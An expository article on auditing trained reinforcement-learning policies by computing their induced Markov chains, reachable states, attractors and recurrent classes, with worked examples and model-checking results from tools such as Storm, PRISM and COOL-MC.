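# Auditing Learned Agents by the States They Can Reach and Where They Settle

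## States, transitions and long-run behaviour of a frozen policy

Reinforcement learning trains software to make a series of decisions. The software, or agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens next. Over many repetitions, the training procedure adjusts the agent's rule for choosing actions so that the rewards increase. Developers want to use such agents where mistakes have serious consequences, such as in autonomous driving and energy systems. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the lack of rigorous guarantees about behaviour as a major barrier to doing so.

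The agent's rule stops changing when training ends, so an auditor (anyone who has to judge whether the agent is fit for use) has a fixed object to examine. The auditor can run the agent and watch what it does. An auditor who knows how the environment responds to each action can also combine that knowledge with the rule to compute which situations the agent can reach and which ones it will never leave once it enters them. The concepts for this come from the theory of Markov chains.

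### The environment and the policy

The standard model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process. Van Roy (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes Lecture Notes 01*, specifies one by a set of states S, a set of actions A and transition probabilities P, where P(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. In one of his examples, a queue at a service station, the state is the number of people waiting. At each step a new customer arrives with some fixed probability, and the station can work in a slow mode or in a more expensive fast mode, which is more likely to clear one customer. The process is called "Markov" because how the queue reached its present length does not affect what happens next.

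Training also needs a reward function, but S, A and P are enough to determine where an agent with a frozen policy goes. P, the auditor's transition model, describes how the environment moves from state to state under each action. Van Roy describes a Markov decision process as a "hypothesis" about the environment, a useful warning that whatever an auditor computes from P holds for the real environment only to the extent that P is accurate.

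A policy, written π, is the rule an agent uses to choose actions. It gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. "Use the fast mode when more than ten people are waiting" is a deterministic policy, because the queue length determines the action. A policy that becomes more likely to use the fast mode as the queue grows is stochastic. Often the policy is a neural network that takes a description of the state as input and outputs an action or a set of probabilities. A frozen policy is a trained policy that no longer learns. It may still choose actions at random, but the probability of each action in a given state stays the same.

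Policies of this kind, called "stationary", depend only on the current state, which is a real restriction. In *Markov Decision Processes Lecture Notes 02* (2025), Van Roy gives the example of a traveller on a road network who picks at random among the moves that do not lead straight back to the previous junction. The next junction depends on the previous one as well as the current one, so the sequence of junctions is not a Markov chain, although the sequence of pairs (previous junction, current junction) is. Similarly, if an agent has memory, whatever it remembers must be counted as part of the state.

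### The induced Markov chain

Once someone has fixed the policy, no choices remain, and every state has definite odds for the next state. The formula is

P_π(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a|s) · P(s′|s, a)

Under a frozen policy, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is the chance that the policy picks an action in s times the chance that the action leads to s′, summed over all actions. These probabilities form a table with one row and one column for every state, called the induced Markov chain.

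The sum merges the randomness of the policy with that of the environment. Suppose that in some state the policy picks a sound action 99 times in 100 and a bad one once in 100, and the bad action always leads to a breakdown. The entry for the breakdown is 0.01. The entry is the same if the policy always picks the sound action but that action leads to a breakdown once in 100 times. These entries are enough to predict where the agent goes, but to decide what to repair, the auditor has to examine π and P separately.

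Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) write in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that the induced chain "fully characterizes the observable behavior" of a policy. An outside observer cannot distinguish two policies with the same chain in the same environment, even if one network relies mostly on the fuel gauge and the other on the map coordinates. The claim is correct for behaviour inside the model, but it does not cover states that the modeller left out.

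If both the environment and the policy are deterministic, each row of the table has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The transition graph, which draws the chain as states and arrows, then has exactly one arrow leaving each state.

### Eight states without chance

Take an environment with eight states and no chance anywhere. The arrows are:

8 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 1

7 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 5

For example, the agent could be a warehouse robot. States 1, 2 and 3 are loading, driving and unloading, which form the working loop. State 4 is a wrong aisle. States 5 and 6 are a trap, where the robot moves back and forth between two corners forever.

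A trace is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one run. Starting from state 1, the robot cycles through states 1, 2 and 3 in order for as long as the run lasts. No trace from state 1 contains the trap, so an auditor who has only those traces has no evidence that the trap exists.

The reachable set contains the permitted starting states and every state the agent can enter from them. If the robot always starts in state 1, the reachable set is {1, 2, 3}. If it may also start in state 8, the set is {1, 2, 3, 8}. The full state space has eight states in both cases, and the policy defines an action even in those the agent cannot reach. An off-path state is one that the agent does not visit in its ordinary runs but for which its policy defines an action.

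*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines a state s′ as reachable from s if there is some number of steps after which the probability of being in s′ is greater than zero, even if it is only one in a billion. A reachable state can therefore be off-path, meaning that the agent could enter it but nobody has seen it do so in practice.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes how to build the chain for a stochastic policy without visiting unreachable states. The procedure starts at the initial state and, in each state it reaches, follows only the actions to which the policy gives a positive probability. This leaves one action per state if the policy is deterministic, but if a network's final layer gives every action a positive probability, however small, no actions are excluded and the reachable set is as large as the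 environment allows.

The robot does not settle in every state it can reach. In a deterministic transition graph, an attractor is a state or cycle that the agent never leaves once it enters. An attractor's basin is the set of states from which the agent ends up in that attractor. The robot's eight states include two attractors, the working loop {1, 2, 3} and the trap {5, 6}. The loop's basin is {1, 2, 3, 8} and the trap's basin is {4, 5, 6, 7}, so each basin contains half of the states.

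The basins cover every state in any such graph, not just in this example. Dash (2026) repeats the standard proof in the preprint *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*. Because the number of states is finite, a path from any state must eventually return to a state it has already visited. Each state has only one outgoing arrow, so the path repeats from then on. Every state therefore leads to exactly one cycle, counting a state with an arrow to itself as a cycle of length one.

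Dash applies this to small neural networks trained to steer an agent to a goal cell on grids of 8×8 and 12×12 cells. The network estimates how good each neighbouring cell is for reaching the goal, and the agent moves to the neighbour with the highest estimate. Each goal produces its own set of arrows. The designer wants the agent to settle at the goal cell, which Dash treats as a place where the agent stops. Every other attractor is a failure, either a loop of several cells or a single wrong cell where the agent stands still. A standstill can occur at the edge of the grid, because an agent that tries to move off the grid stays where it is. If the network rates that move highest, the agent repeats it forever. In these experiments every cell is a permitted start, so the reachable set is the whole grid and every basin matters.

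The trap's importance is less clear for the warehouse robot, because it depends on where the robot starts and whether anything disturbs it. If the robot always starts in state 1 and nothing disturbs it, it never enters the trap's basin. But if a worker switches it on in state 7 or pushes it into the wrong aisle, it will be in the basin and never return to its task.

### The same states with a rare slip

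Now suppose that from state 3 the robot still goes to state 1 with probability 0.99, but goes to state 4 with probability 0.01. All other transitions stay the same.

The reachable set from state 1 grows from three states to six, and the long-run behaviour changes even more. In a stochastic chain, the counterpart of an attractor is a recurrent class, a set of states that all lead to one another and to no state outside the set. The loop was a recurrent class before the slip, but it now has an exit, so states 1, 2 and 3 are transient and the trap is the only recurrent class left.

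The lecture notes *Section 9 Recurrence and transience* classify a state by the probability that the chain ever returns to it after leaving. The state is recurrent if that probability is 1 and transient if it is less than 1, in which case the expected number of visits is finite. State 1 has a return probability of 0.99, so the chain returns to it 99 times on average, or visits it 100 times counting the start. The notes also prove that, in a finite chain, a group of mutually reachable states is transient if the chain can leave the group and recurrent if it cannot. An auditor can therefore find the recurrent classes by checking only which transition probabilities are above zero.

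When transitions are random, a state may not belong to a single basin. Suppose that state 3 never slips, but that state 4 leads to the trap half the time and to state 8 otherwise. A robot in state 4 would then be equally likely to end in the trap or in the working loop. In a chain with two recurrent classes like these, the auditor has to give, for each state, the probability of ending in each class. If state 3 can slip, the robot ends in the trap with probability 1 from every state.

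To find how long the loop lasts on average, we can use the method in *Section 8 Hitting times* and write an equation based on what happens first. Let h be the average number of steps from state 1 until the robot enters state 4. Each pass through the loop takes three steps, the last of which leaves state 3. With probability 0.99, that step returns the robot to state 1, where the average remaining time is again h. Otherwise, the robot enters state 4. So h = 3 + 0.99h, which gives h = 300. A few very long runs raise this average, and about half of all runs enter state 4 within 207 steps.

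A test run of 60 steps from state 1 leaves state 3 twenty times, so it misses the slip with probability 0.99^20, about 0.82. Ten such runs all miss it with probability 0.99^200, about 0.13, which is also the chance that a single run of 600 steps never leaves the loop.

The finite-horizon and eventual results differ here. The probability that the robot enters state 4 is about 0.18 within 60 steps and 1 eventually, so an auditor who reports either figure has to make clear which it is. Dash makes the same distinction, with one set for the cells from which the agent reaches the goal within the permitted number of steps and a larger one for the cells from which it eventually does so. On the open 8×8 grid the limit is 16 steps, while the longest direct route, from corner to opposite corner, takes 14. If the policy makes a detour of a few cells, a starting cell can therefore lie in the goal's basin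 and still count as a failure.

The distinction also determines which probabilities simulation can estimate directly. Van Roy notes that if a finite stretch of a run is enough to tell whether an event has happened, one can estimate its probability by running many simulations and counting. For example, he uses 1,000 simulated runs to estimate the probability that the queue exceeds 20 people at some point in the first 1,000 steps. Counting does not directly give the probability that the queue ever exceeds 20, because if that has not yet happened in a run, it might still happen later, however long the run is.

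There remains the question of how much time the agent spends in each state in the long run. A stationary distribution μ assigns a share μ(s) to each state so that one step of the chain leaves all the shares unchanged:

μ(s′) = Σ_s μ(s) · P_π(s, s′)

*Section 10 Stationary distributions* illustrates a stationary distribution μ with a thousand imagined copies of the chain, spread over the states according to μ. After any number of steps, each state holds roughly the same number of copies as before, though not the same copies. A finite chain always has at least one stationary distribution. It has exactly one if there is a single recurrent class, and infinitely many if there are several. Without the slip, the robot's chain has one stationary distribution with probability a third on each state of the loop, another with probability half on each state of the trap, and every mixture of the two. Which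 one applies depends on the starting state. With the slip, the only stationary distribution is the one on the trap.

These shares are averages over time and do not always match the probability of finding the robot in a state at a particular step. Without the slip, a robot that starts in state 1 is there only at every third step, so the probability of finding it there never settles at a third. Van Roy makes the same point with a chain that flips between two states, where the average over time converges but the probabilities at single steps do not.

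The sharp change from loop to trap can mislead, because any slip probability above zero produces it. If the probability were one in a billion, the trap would still be the only recurrent class and would still hold the entire stationary distribution, but the loop would last three billion steps on average. At one step per second that is about 95 years, so the robot's owner could reasonably ignore the trap. The recurrent classes depend only on which transitions are possible, while the waiting times also depend on how probable they are. An audit that reports the classes without the times can therefore make a good machine look faulty.

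### Running the agent or computing the chain

Behavioural testing is one of two ways to audit the robot. The auditor runs the agent from chosen starting states for a chosen number of steps and judges the traces. This requires a working agent and somewhere to run it, but no transition model. Gross and colleagues point out that when the environment involves chance, the same policy may succeed on one run and fail on the next. A single trace therefore provides little evidence, and the auditor has to reason statistically from many.

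A structural audit uses π and P to compute the frozen policy's reachable set and its attractors or recurrent classes. For the robot, this means following a handful of arrows, and it finds the trap whether the slip has a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001. Ten test runs of 60 steps would have an 87% chance of catching the more frequent slip and about a 2% chance of catching the rarer one. But the structural audit needs the policy's response in every state it covers and a transition model that someone has to write down and justify. If that model leaves out the arrow from 3 to 4, an audit from state 1 will incorrectly show the robot working forever.

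Marzari and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot rule out rare failures, and that checking a policy one decision at a time is also insufficient because small errors can add up over a long run. They acknowledge that reasoning over whole trajectories requires modelling the dynamics and tracking uncertainty over many steps, which severely limits the size of system such methods can handle. Most of these methods therefore work with simplified versions of the problem.

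## The case for enumerating every state a policy can reach

Supporters of structural audits distinguish a policy from the record of what it has done. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) describes a firm's price history as "one path through a learned policy", which does not show how the policy would respond in unobserved states. An anonymous technical disclosure, *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems* (2026), proposes analysing the "full counterfactual structure" of trained policies, meaning their responses in every state, visited or not.

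Both works are about pricing, but the argument applies to any frozen policy:

1. The induced Markov chain fixes everything an outside observer can see the agent do.
2. A trace is one path through that chain.
3. Starting states that testers rarely or never try can lead to different long-run outcomes.
4. An auditor who computes the chain can therefore answer questions that traces leave open.

### Whether the premises hold

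The chain determines which states an agent visits, but not always which actions it takes. In the top left corner of Dash's grids, moving up and moving left both leave the agent where it is. A policy that moves up there has the same arrow at that corner as one that moves left, although a record of their actions would distinguish them. If the choice of action itself matters, perhaps because one action wears out a motor, the auditor should store the action with each arrow.

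Some agents also see only part of the state. *COOL-MC* (2026), a paper on policies for maintaining a network of bridges, covers this case by writing the agent's action as π(O(s)), where O(s) is what the agent observes in state s. For a deterministic policy, the probability of moving from s to s′ is then P(s′|s, π(O(s))). A robot that cannot distinguish two aisles takes the same action in both, but that action may lead to different places. The auditor therefore has to build the chain from the states of the environment and not from what the agent sees. (In the bridge problem the agent sees everything, so the two coincide.)

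A trace is only one path, and *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) makes this limitation more precise. If a trace records at least one successor for every state in it, the Markov chain most likely to produce it has exactly the states and transitions in the trace, ignoring any states that the chain could not reach from the trace's first state. Suppose the warehouse robot has a 1% chance of slipping out of its working loop, but a test run contains no slip. In the chain that best fits this run, the robot cannot slip. An auditor who suspects that it can needs evidence from outside the trace.

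A tester learns more from a single trace when the policy and its environment are both deterministic. As soon as a state repeats, the tester knows the rest of the run and where the agent would end up from every state along the way. The only states left to check are those the run did not visit.

Other starting states can lead elsewhere, but how often they do depends on the agents. Eschenbaum and Meylahn trained and then froze 1,800 pairs of pricing agents, each pair with 225 joint states. In 97.7% of cases, the agents went from their last training state to the attractor with the largest basin, so one ordinary trace would usually have been enough to find the main attractor. By contrast, where Dash's agents end up depends heavily on where they start.

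The conclusion also requires access, which the premises do not supply. According to Eschenbaum and Meylahn, an auditor would have to identify the policy's state variables, the states that can occur, the available actions, how much history the policy uses and the rule by which one state follows another. The auditor must then obtain the policy's action in each of those states. The auditor does not need source code or training data, but must check that the policy examined is the one in use.

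### Finding every cycle and basin

If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, a short procedure is enough:

1. In each state, query the policy for its action and use the transition model to record the successor.
2. Pick a state without a label and follow the arrows, noting each state on the way, until the path comes to a state that it has already visited or that already has a label.
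3. If the path has returned to one of its own states, the states from that one onwards form a new cycle. Give the cycle a new label, and give the same label to the states that led to it.
4. If the path has run into a state with a label from an earlier round, give that label to every state on the path.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every state has a label.

For the warehouse robot without the slip, a path from state 1 goes through 2 and 3 and back to 1, so these three states form a cycle, labeled A. A path from state 4 goes to 5, then 6, then back to 5, so 5 and 6 form a second cycle, labeled B, and state 4 gets the same label. State 7 leads to state 4, so it gets label B, and state 8 leads to state 1, so it gets label A. After eight queries, the auditor has found both attractors and both basins.

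The procedure always finishes, because with one arrow per state every path ends in a cycle. The auditor queries and labels each state once, so the work grows linearly with the number of states. If only some starting states are permitted, the auditor needs to query only the states reachable from them. The work can still be prohibitive, because each variable added to the description multiplies the number of states. If chance affects which state comes next, a state can have several arrows, and the auditor needs a model checker to compute the probabilities.

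### Goal-reaching agents on small grids

In a single-author preprint from May 2026, Dash applied this kind of procedure to goal-reaching networks. Each goal has its own set of arrows, so a complete audit of one network on the open 8×8 grid covers 64 goals with 64 arrows each, or 4,096 arrows. On the 12×12 grid, it covers 20,736. All of the experiments ran on an ordinary processor without a graphics card.

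Each network trained for 500 episodes and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. The main setting used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimate for a cell using the estimate for the next cell. Dash compared this setting with four variants: Monte Carlo learning, which uses the reward from the whole episode; training with more goals at the edge of the grid; the 12×12 grid; and an 8×8 grid with walls and a narrow passage. Each setting had 20 seeds, meaning 20 networks that differed only in the random numbers used during training.

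Dash then tested every network on every pair of start and goal. In the main setting, the agents reached the goal within 16 steps from 44% of starts on average, ranging from 26% to 67% across seeds. Success during training poorly predicted these differences. The best network had succeeded in 39% of its training episodes and one of the two worst in 41%. Practising edge goals more often raised the average only to 46% and widened the range to 15–70%.

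The agent's moves from the cells next to the goal were a good predictor of failure. Dash defines local goal support as the share of the goal's neighbouring cells from which the agent steps directly into the goal. If it does so from two of four neighbours, for example, the support is 0.5.

If the goal has zero support, meaning that no neighbouring cell has an arrow into it, an agent that starts elsewhere can never reach the goal. The agent moves one cell at a time, so it has to enter from a neighbouring cell.

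The reverse does not hold, because all four neighbours may lead into the goal while more distant cells lead to a loop on the other side of the grid. In the main setting, Dash found 34 goals away from the edge with full support but a success rate below 75%. On average, the agent reached these goals from 59% of starts, and the largest wrong attractor captured 32% of cells.

In the main setting, a goal counts as a failure if the agent reaches it from fewer than a quarter of the starts. Only about 17% of these failures had zero support, so Dash also tried a looser rule that predicts failure whenever support is 0.5 or less. The rule has no proof, but 92.1% of the goals it flagged did fail (precision), and it flagged 92.9% of the failures (recall). Applying it takes at most four arrows per goal.

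These figures need to be compared with the failure rate, because always predicting failure would be right that often. According to Dash's tables, about 52% of goals in the main setting failed, and the rule was right 92% of the time. On the 12×12 grid, about 78% of goals failed and the rule was right 88% of the time, a much smaller improvement over always predicting failure.

To describe how agents fail, Dash sorted the 7,760 graphs from all five settings (one graph per combination of network and goal) into four regimes. The sorting uses basin sizes and a fragmentation index, the probability that two cells picked at random lead to different attractors.

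| Regime | Rule | Share of graphs | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-dominant | At least 75% of cells lead to the goal | 17.4% | 0.944 |
| Competitor-dominated | One wrong attractor captures at least half of the cells, and more than the goal does | 54.1% | 0.073 |
| Fragmented | No basin is that large, and the fragmentation index is at least 0.3 | 24.5% | 0.244 |
| Partial or contested | All other graphs | 4.0% | 0.554 |

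The same network can produce very different regimes for different goals. One network in the main setting reached the goal at (3,4) from every start. For the nearby goal at (4,3), most of the grid led into a loop elsewhere. The goal at (7,3), on the edge, had no support, and several wrong attractors divided the grid between them.

The shares in the table are a poor guide to rates for a typical agent. More than a third of the graphs come from the 12×12 grid, where only 9.6% were goal-dominant, compared with 34.1% in the main setting. Dash also chose the cut-offs by hand to match patterns in the maps. Still, most graphs in three of the five settings, including the main one, fall into the competitor-dominated regime, so the usual problem in those settings was a single large trap.

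### Running the agent from every start instead

An obvious objection to this use of the graph is that an auditor could get the same success rates without knowing about attractors. Dash's grids are small enough to run the agent from every cell, and all of the success rates above come from Dash's runs of this kind. One run per start is enough because neither the agent nor the environment involves chance.

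The objection is correct about the success rates. The graph takes less computation, because running 63 starts for up to 16 steps each can take 1,008 steps per goal, while the graph needs 63 arrows. The difference hardly matters on a grid this small. It would matter if the agent had to run for thousands of steps, since longer runs add to the computation for running every start but not for building the graph.

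Unlike a success rate, the graph shows why an agent fails. An agent that reaches a goal from 20% of starts might have one large trap or five small ones, which need different repairs. Dash suggests improving entry to the goal where support is weak, weakening the competing attractor where there is one, and changing exploration or the choice of training goals where the grid is fragmented. The experiments do not test any of these repairs.

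The graph also covers what happens after the test ends, so unlike the success rate, it distinguishes slow agents from trapped ones. Dash's tables indicate that almost none of the failures were merely slow. For goals with low support in the main setting, the success rate is 0.095 and the goal's basin contains 0.109 of the cells. The basin figure is higher because it includes the goal cell, which the success rate leaves out. With that corrected, the figures agree, and they also agree to within rounding in the other four settings.

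Almost none of the failing agents would ever have reached the goal, even with a longer time limit. A tester with only the success rates could not know this, but one who kept the full traces could have learned much of it by looking for repeated cells. For these agents, the structural audit explains the test results without overturning any of them. Dash's study does not show that the audit would find failures a thorough tester had missed, because the tests tried every start.

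### Policies with the same chain

Even a complete and accurate chain does not show how a policy arrives at its actions. Gross and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy and trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, all on the same data but with different seeds. Of these, 82 completed all five jobs with probability 1 and had identical induced chains. The other 18 failed in various ways, and some never completed the task.

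The researchers then measured how strongly each of the ten inputs affected each network's output. The order of the inputs by strength differed among the 82 networks, even though they all drove the taxi identically. The rankings printed in the study differ only modestly. In all of them, the signal that the task is over comes first and the signal that a passenger is on board comes fifth, while fuel is second in some and third in others.

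To find out whether hidden differences matter, Gross and colleagues took five policies with identical chains and made the task longer. These are the probabilities of completing every job:

| Jobs required | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.176 | 0.94 |
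| 8 | 0.0 | 0.23 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 9 or 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An auditor of the five-job task would have had no reason to prefer any of these policies, but with seven jobs, one always succeeds and two always fail. The number of completed jobs is one of the inputs, so a longer task takes the networks into states that were not in their training data, where nothing in the five-job chain constrains their behavior.

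Combining the policies helped somewhat. A majority vote among the five succeeded with certainty up to seven jobs and failed from eight onwards. The researchers also built a model that allowed every action at least one of the five would choose. It always included a way to complete the task, even with ten jobs, and had 6,209 states compared with 72,064 in the full model. However, someone still has to compute which of the allowed actions to take.

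The experiment does not count against structural audits as such, because the researchers found the differences by computing new chains for the longer tasks. An auditor who knows in advance that the taxi may have to do seven jobs can do the same. The problem arises when the task changes in a way that nobody has included in the model.

Policies with identical chains can also differ within the original task, because the comparison covers only states that the taxi can reach from its initial state. Likewise, two warehouse robots that start in state 1 and follow the same working loop have identical chains, even if one would return from the wrong aisle and the other would get stuck there. An auditor can distinguish them by adding the wrong aisle to the permitted starting states.

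The study, a technical report by Gross and colleagues, is less clear about whether the feature rankings explain any of this. It shows that the rankings differ and that the policies later diverge, but not that one predicts the other. The researchers leave the question of how feature rankings relate to particular changes in the environment to future work.

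## Computing exact probabilities with a model checker

When the policy or its environment involves chance, following the arrows shows where an agent can go but not how likely it is to get there. To compute that probability, an auditor needs a model checker, a program that takes a description of a system's states and transitions and proves or computes properties of it. PRISM and Storm are two widely used probabilistic model checkers. They analyze the whole chain, so their results have no sampling error.

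### Writing the question as a formula

Auditors put their questions to these programs in probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL. They first attach labels to sets of states. For the warehouse robot, the label "trap" could stand for states 5 and 6. A reachability query then asks how likely the robot is to enter a state with that label. In the notation of Storm's *Properties*, the query is

`P=? [ F "trap" ]`

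P stands for probability, and F means the condition holds at some point in the future. `F<=60` restricts the query to the first 60 steps. An auditor with a limit in mind can replace `=?` with that limit, as in `P<0.05 [ F<=60 "trap" ]`, which is either true or false. According to PRISM's *The P operator*, the result for a given state depends on the paths that start there, so the same robot can pass from one starting state and fail from another.

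The operator U ("until") sets a condition that must hold until the robot reaches the target. The query `P=? [ !"loading" U "trap" ]` computes the probability that the robot enters the trap without loading again first (the exclamation mark means "not"). From state 2, with the 1% slip, this probability is 0.01, because the robot enters the trap before loading only if it slips the next time it leaves state 3.

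PCTL cannot express how an agent spends its time in the long run, so the tools extend it. PRISM adds a steady-state operator, S, which its documentation uses to state that a queue's long-run probability of being more than 75% full is below 0.05. For the robot, `S=? [ "trap" ]` gives the long-run probability of being in the trap, which is 1 with the slip. Without the slip, it is 0 starting from state 1 and 1 starting from state 7. Storm's counterpart to S is LRA, short for "long-run average".

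PRISM also allows nested operators. For example, an auditor can compute how likely an agent is to reach a state from which the long-run probability of failure exceeds 0.9. The inner operator identifies these states, so nobody has to label them in advance.

### Solving for the probability of the trap

To answer a reachability query, the checker solves one equation per state. Let x₁ be the probability that the robot ever enters the trap from state 1, and likewise for the other states. States 5 and 6 are in the trap, so x₅ = x₆ = 1. In every other state, the probability is the average over the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is:

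x₁ = x₂

x₂ = x₃

x₃ = 0.99·x₁ + 0.01·x₄

x₄ = x₅

x₇ = x₄

x₈ = x₁

Substitution gives x₁ = 0.99·x₁ + 0.01, so x₁ = 1, as expected when the trap is the only recurrent class.

Without the slip, the same substitution gives x₁ = x₁, which is true of any number. The correct value is 0, since no path leads from the loop to the trap. A checker therefore has to search the graph first and assign 0 to every state that cannot reach the target. The remaining equations then have exactly one solution.

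The equations are more useful to an auditor when the agent can end up in several places. Suppose that from state 3 the robot can also reach a charging dock, where it stays for good. It docks with probability 0.03, still slips with probability 0.01, and now returns to loading with probability 0.96. Then x₁ = 0.96·x₁ + 0.01, so x₁ = 0.25. The robot therefore has a 25% chance of ending in the trap and a 75% chance of ending at the dock.

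With a limit on the number of steps, the checker works backwards from the end. Let x₁(n) be the probability of entering the trap from state 1 within n steps. With no steps left, the probability is 1 in the trap and 0 elsewhere. Each additional step applies the same weighted average to the values already computed. For the original robot with the slip and no dock, one pass through the loop takes three steps, so

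x₁(n) = 0.99·x₁(n−3) + 0.01·x₄(n−3)

This gives x₁(3) = 0, because by then the robot can have reached the wrong aisle (state 4) but not the trap. The probability is 0.01 after six steps and 1 − 0.99^19, or about 0.174, after 60. The probability of entering state 4 within 60 steps, given earlier, is slightly higher at 0.182, because a robot that slips on its sixtieth step has no time left to reach state 5. The answer therefore depends on whether the auditor counts the wrong aisle as part of the trap.

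### Building the chain from the initial state

The robot's chain fits on a page, but a trained network may face millions of states. Gross, Jansen, Junges and Pérez addressed this in the 2022 conference paper *COOL-MC*, which introduced the open-source tool of that name. (Several later papers that apply the tool share its main title, including the study of bridge maintenance mentioned earlier.) The auditor supplies a trained policy, a query and a model of the environment in the PRISM language. In that language, the robot's slip takes one line:

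`[return] s=3 -> 0.99:(s'=1) + 0.01:(s'=4);`

If the robot is in state 3 and takes the action "return", it moves to state 1 with probability 0.99 and to state 4 with probability 0.01. From such lines, COOL-MC builds the induced chain as follows:

1. Put the initial state on a list.
2. Take a state from the list and ask the network for its action there.
3. Look up every state to which that action can lead, and record each transition with its probability.
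4. Add to the list any of these states that the chain does not yet contain.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty, then pass the chain to Storm, which answers the query.

The tool only asks the network for actions and never analyses its weights, so the method works for networks of any size or design. The finished chain leaves out all the actions that the policy does not choose, along with any states that only those actions lead to. The 2022 paper reports these sizes and times, measured on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

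| Environment | States, full process | States, chain | Transitions, full process | Transitions, chain | Building (s) | Checking (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, two jobs | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 | 5 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance, 10×10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 | 226 |
| Collision avoidance, 11×11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 211,956,692 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 | 314 |
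| Collision avoidance, 12×12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 359,797,152 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 | Failed |

Fixing the policy shrinks the taxi's process by a factor of 34 but removes few states in collision avoidance, where an agent has to dodge two moving obstacles on a grid. A 10×10 grid has 100 cells, so there are 100³ ways to place the agent and the obstacles. The chain has exactly that many states, so the policy rules out none of these placements. But it removes three quarters of the transitions, which was enough for Storm to check the chain even though it ran out of memory on the full process.

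The largest chain the researchers checked had 1,771,561 states. Building it took 65 minutes, about two milliseconds per state, and checking it took five minutes. COOL-MC's documentation also identifies building as the bottleneck and says the tool is slower than Storm or PRISM alone but uses less memory. For a 10×10 collision grid, the documentation lists a chain of only 100,000 states, which took 96 seconds to build. Its expected time to a collision also differs from the paper's (291 steps rather than 471), so the two sets of figures probably come from different policies or versions of the model.

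Model checking can run out of time before it runs out of memory. *Turn-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, a 2023 conference paper by Gross, extended the method to several agents that take turns. Gross tried to check two networks playing a simplified Pokémon battle, but the chain for a complete battle was unfinished after 24 hours. An endgame with fewer hit points and one healing potion gave a chain of 6,720 states and took 401 seconds. Checking the same endgame without fixing the policies ran out of memory at 31.5 million states. For larger problems, an auditor needs an abstraction that merges states.

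Some environments are small enough that none of this is necessary. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), Storm or PRISM could check the entire model of intensive-care treatment directly. For that part of the analysis, COOL-MC mainly adds clinical labels to hundreds of states that are identified only by number in the model.

### Policies that choose at random

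The 2022 version of COOL-MC could not represent a policy that randomises, so it replaced such a policy with one that always takes the most probable action. Gross and Spieker removed this restriction in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* by applying the formula for the induced chain to every action with positive probability.

Replacing a policy's random choices with its most probable actions can reverse a result. Gross and Spieker trained a network to play a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, in which the player climbs a wall and has to avoid falling objects. When the policy always took its most probable action, the chain had 8,192 states and the probability of ever colliding with an object was 0. When the policy kept its randomness, the chain had 40,960 states and the probability was 1. Both probabilities are correct, but the first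 is for a different policy from the one they trained.

A collision probability of 1 may still be less alarming than it sounds, because even a very rare mistake, like the robot's slip, becomes certain if the game goes on long enough. Gross and Spieker do not report how long the player survives on average. Their other queries gave the same answer under both treatments. In a 5×5 collision grid, for example, the probability of a collision within 100 steps was 0.84 either way.

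Randomness also makes the audit slower. The Crazy Climber chain took 1,313 seconds instead of 146. In all four tests, the stochastic policy's chain had as many states as the full process, so building it step by step reduced only the number of transitions.

### Ordering platelets for a blood bank

In a preprint from March 2026, also titled *COOL-MC*, Gross applied the tool to a neural network that orders blood platelets, which expire after about five days. The inventory model is based on a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. Its state records the weekday, the stock at each of five ages and any pending order. Demand is random and depends on the weekday. The network has three hidden layers of 256 neurons and was trained for 25,000 episodes, with a shortage penalty five times the penalty for expired units.

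The main query was `P=? [ F<=200 "empty" ]`, the probability that the stock runs out within 200 steps. The model uses one step for the order and another for the day's demand, so 200 steps are 100 days. The probability was 0.029. A second query gave a probability of 0.0105 that the store fills up, which risks waste.

| | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Chain for the stockout query | 5,209 | 41,987 |
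| Chain for the full-store query | 5,115 | 40,770 |
| Full decision process | 1,684,220 | 20,369,593 |

Gross gives no running times, but the chains contain about 0.3% of the states in the full process.

A tester could also have estimated the 2.9% by simulation. With 10,000 runs, the estimate would usually be within about a third of a percentage point. Simulation would be much less helpful for the best possible policy, which Gross computed from the full process. Its stockout probability is about 3 in 10 billion, so a tester would see roughly one stockout in every three billion runs. Comparing the two probabilities also shows how far the trained network is from optimal, which a tester could not learn from the network's own chain alone.

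An until query gave a probability of 0.015 that the stock runs out without having fallen below five units on an earlier day. About half of all stockouts therefore come from a single day of high demand, and a manager who watches for low stock would get no warning of these.

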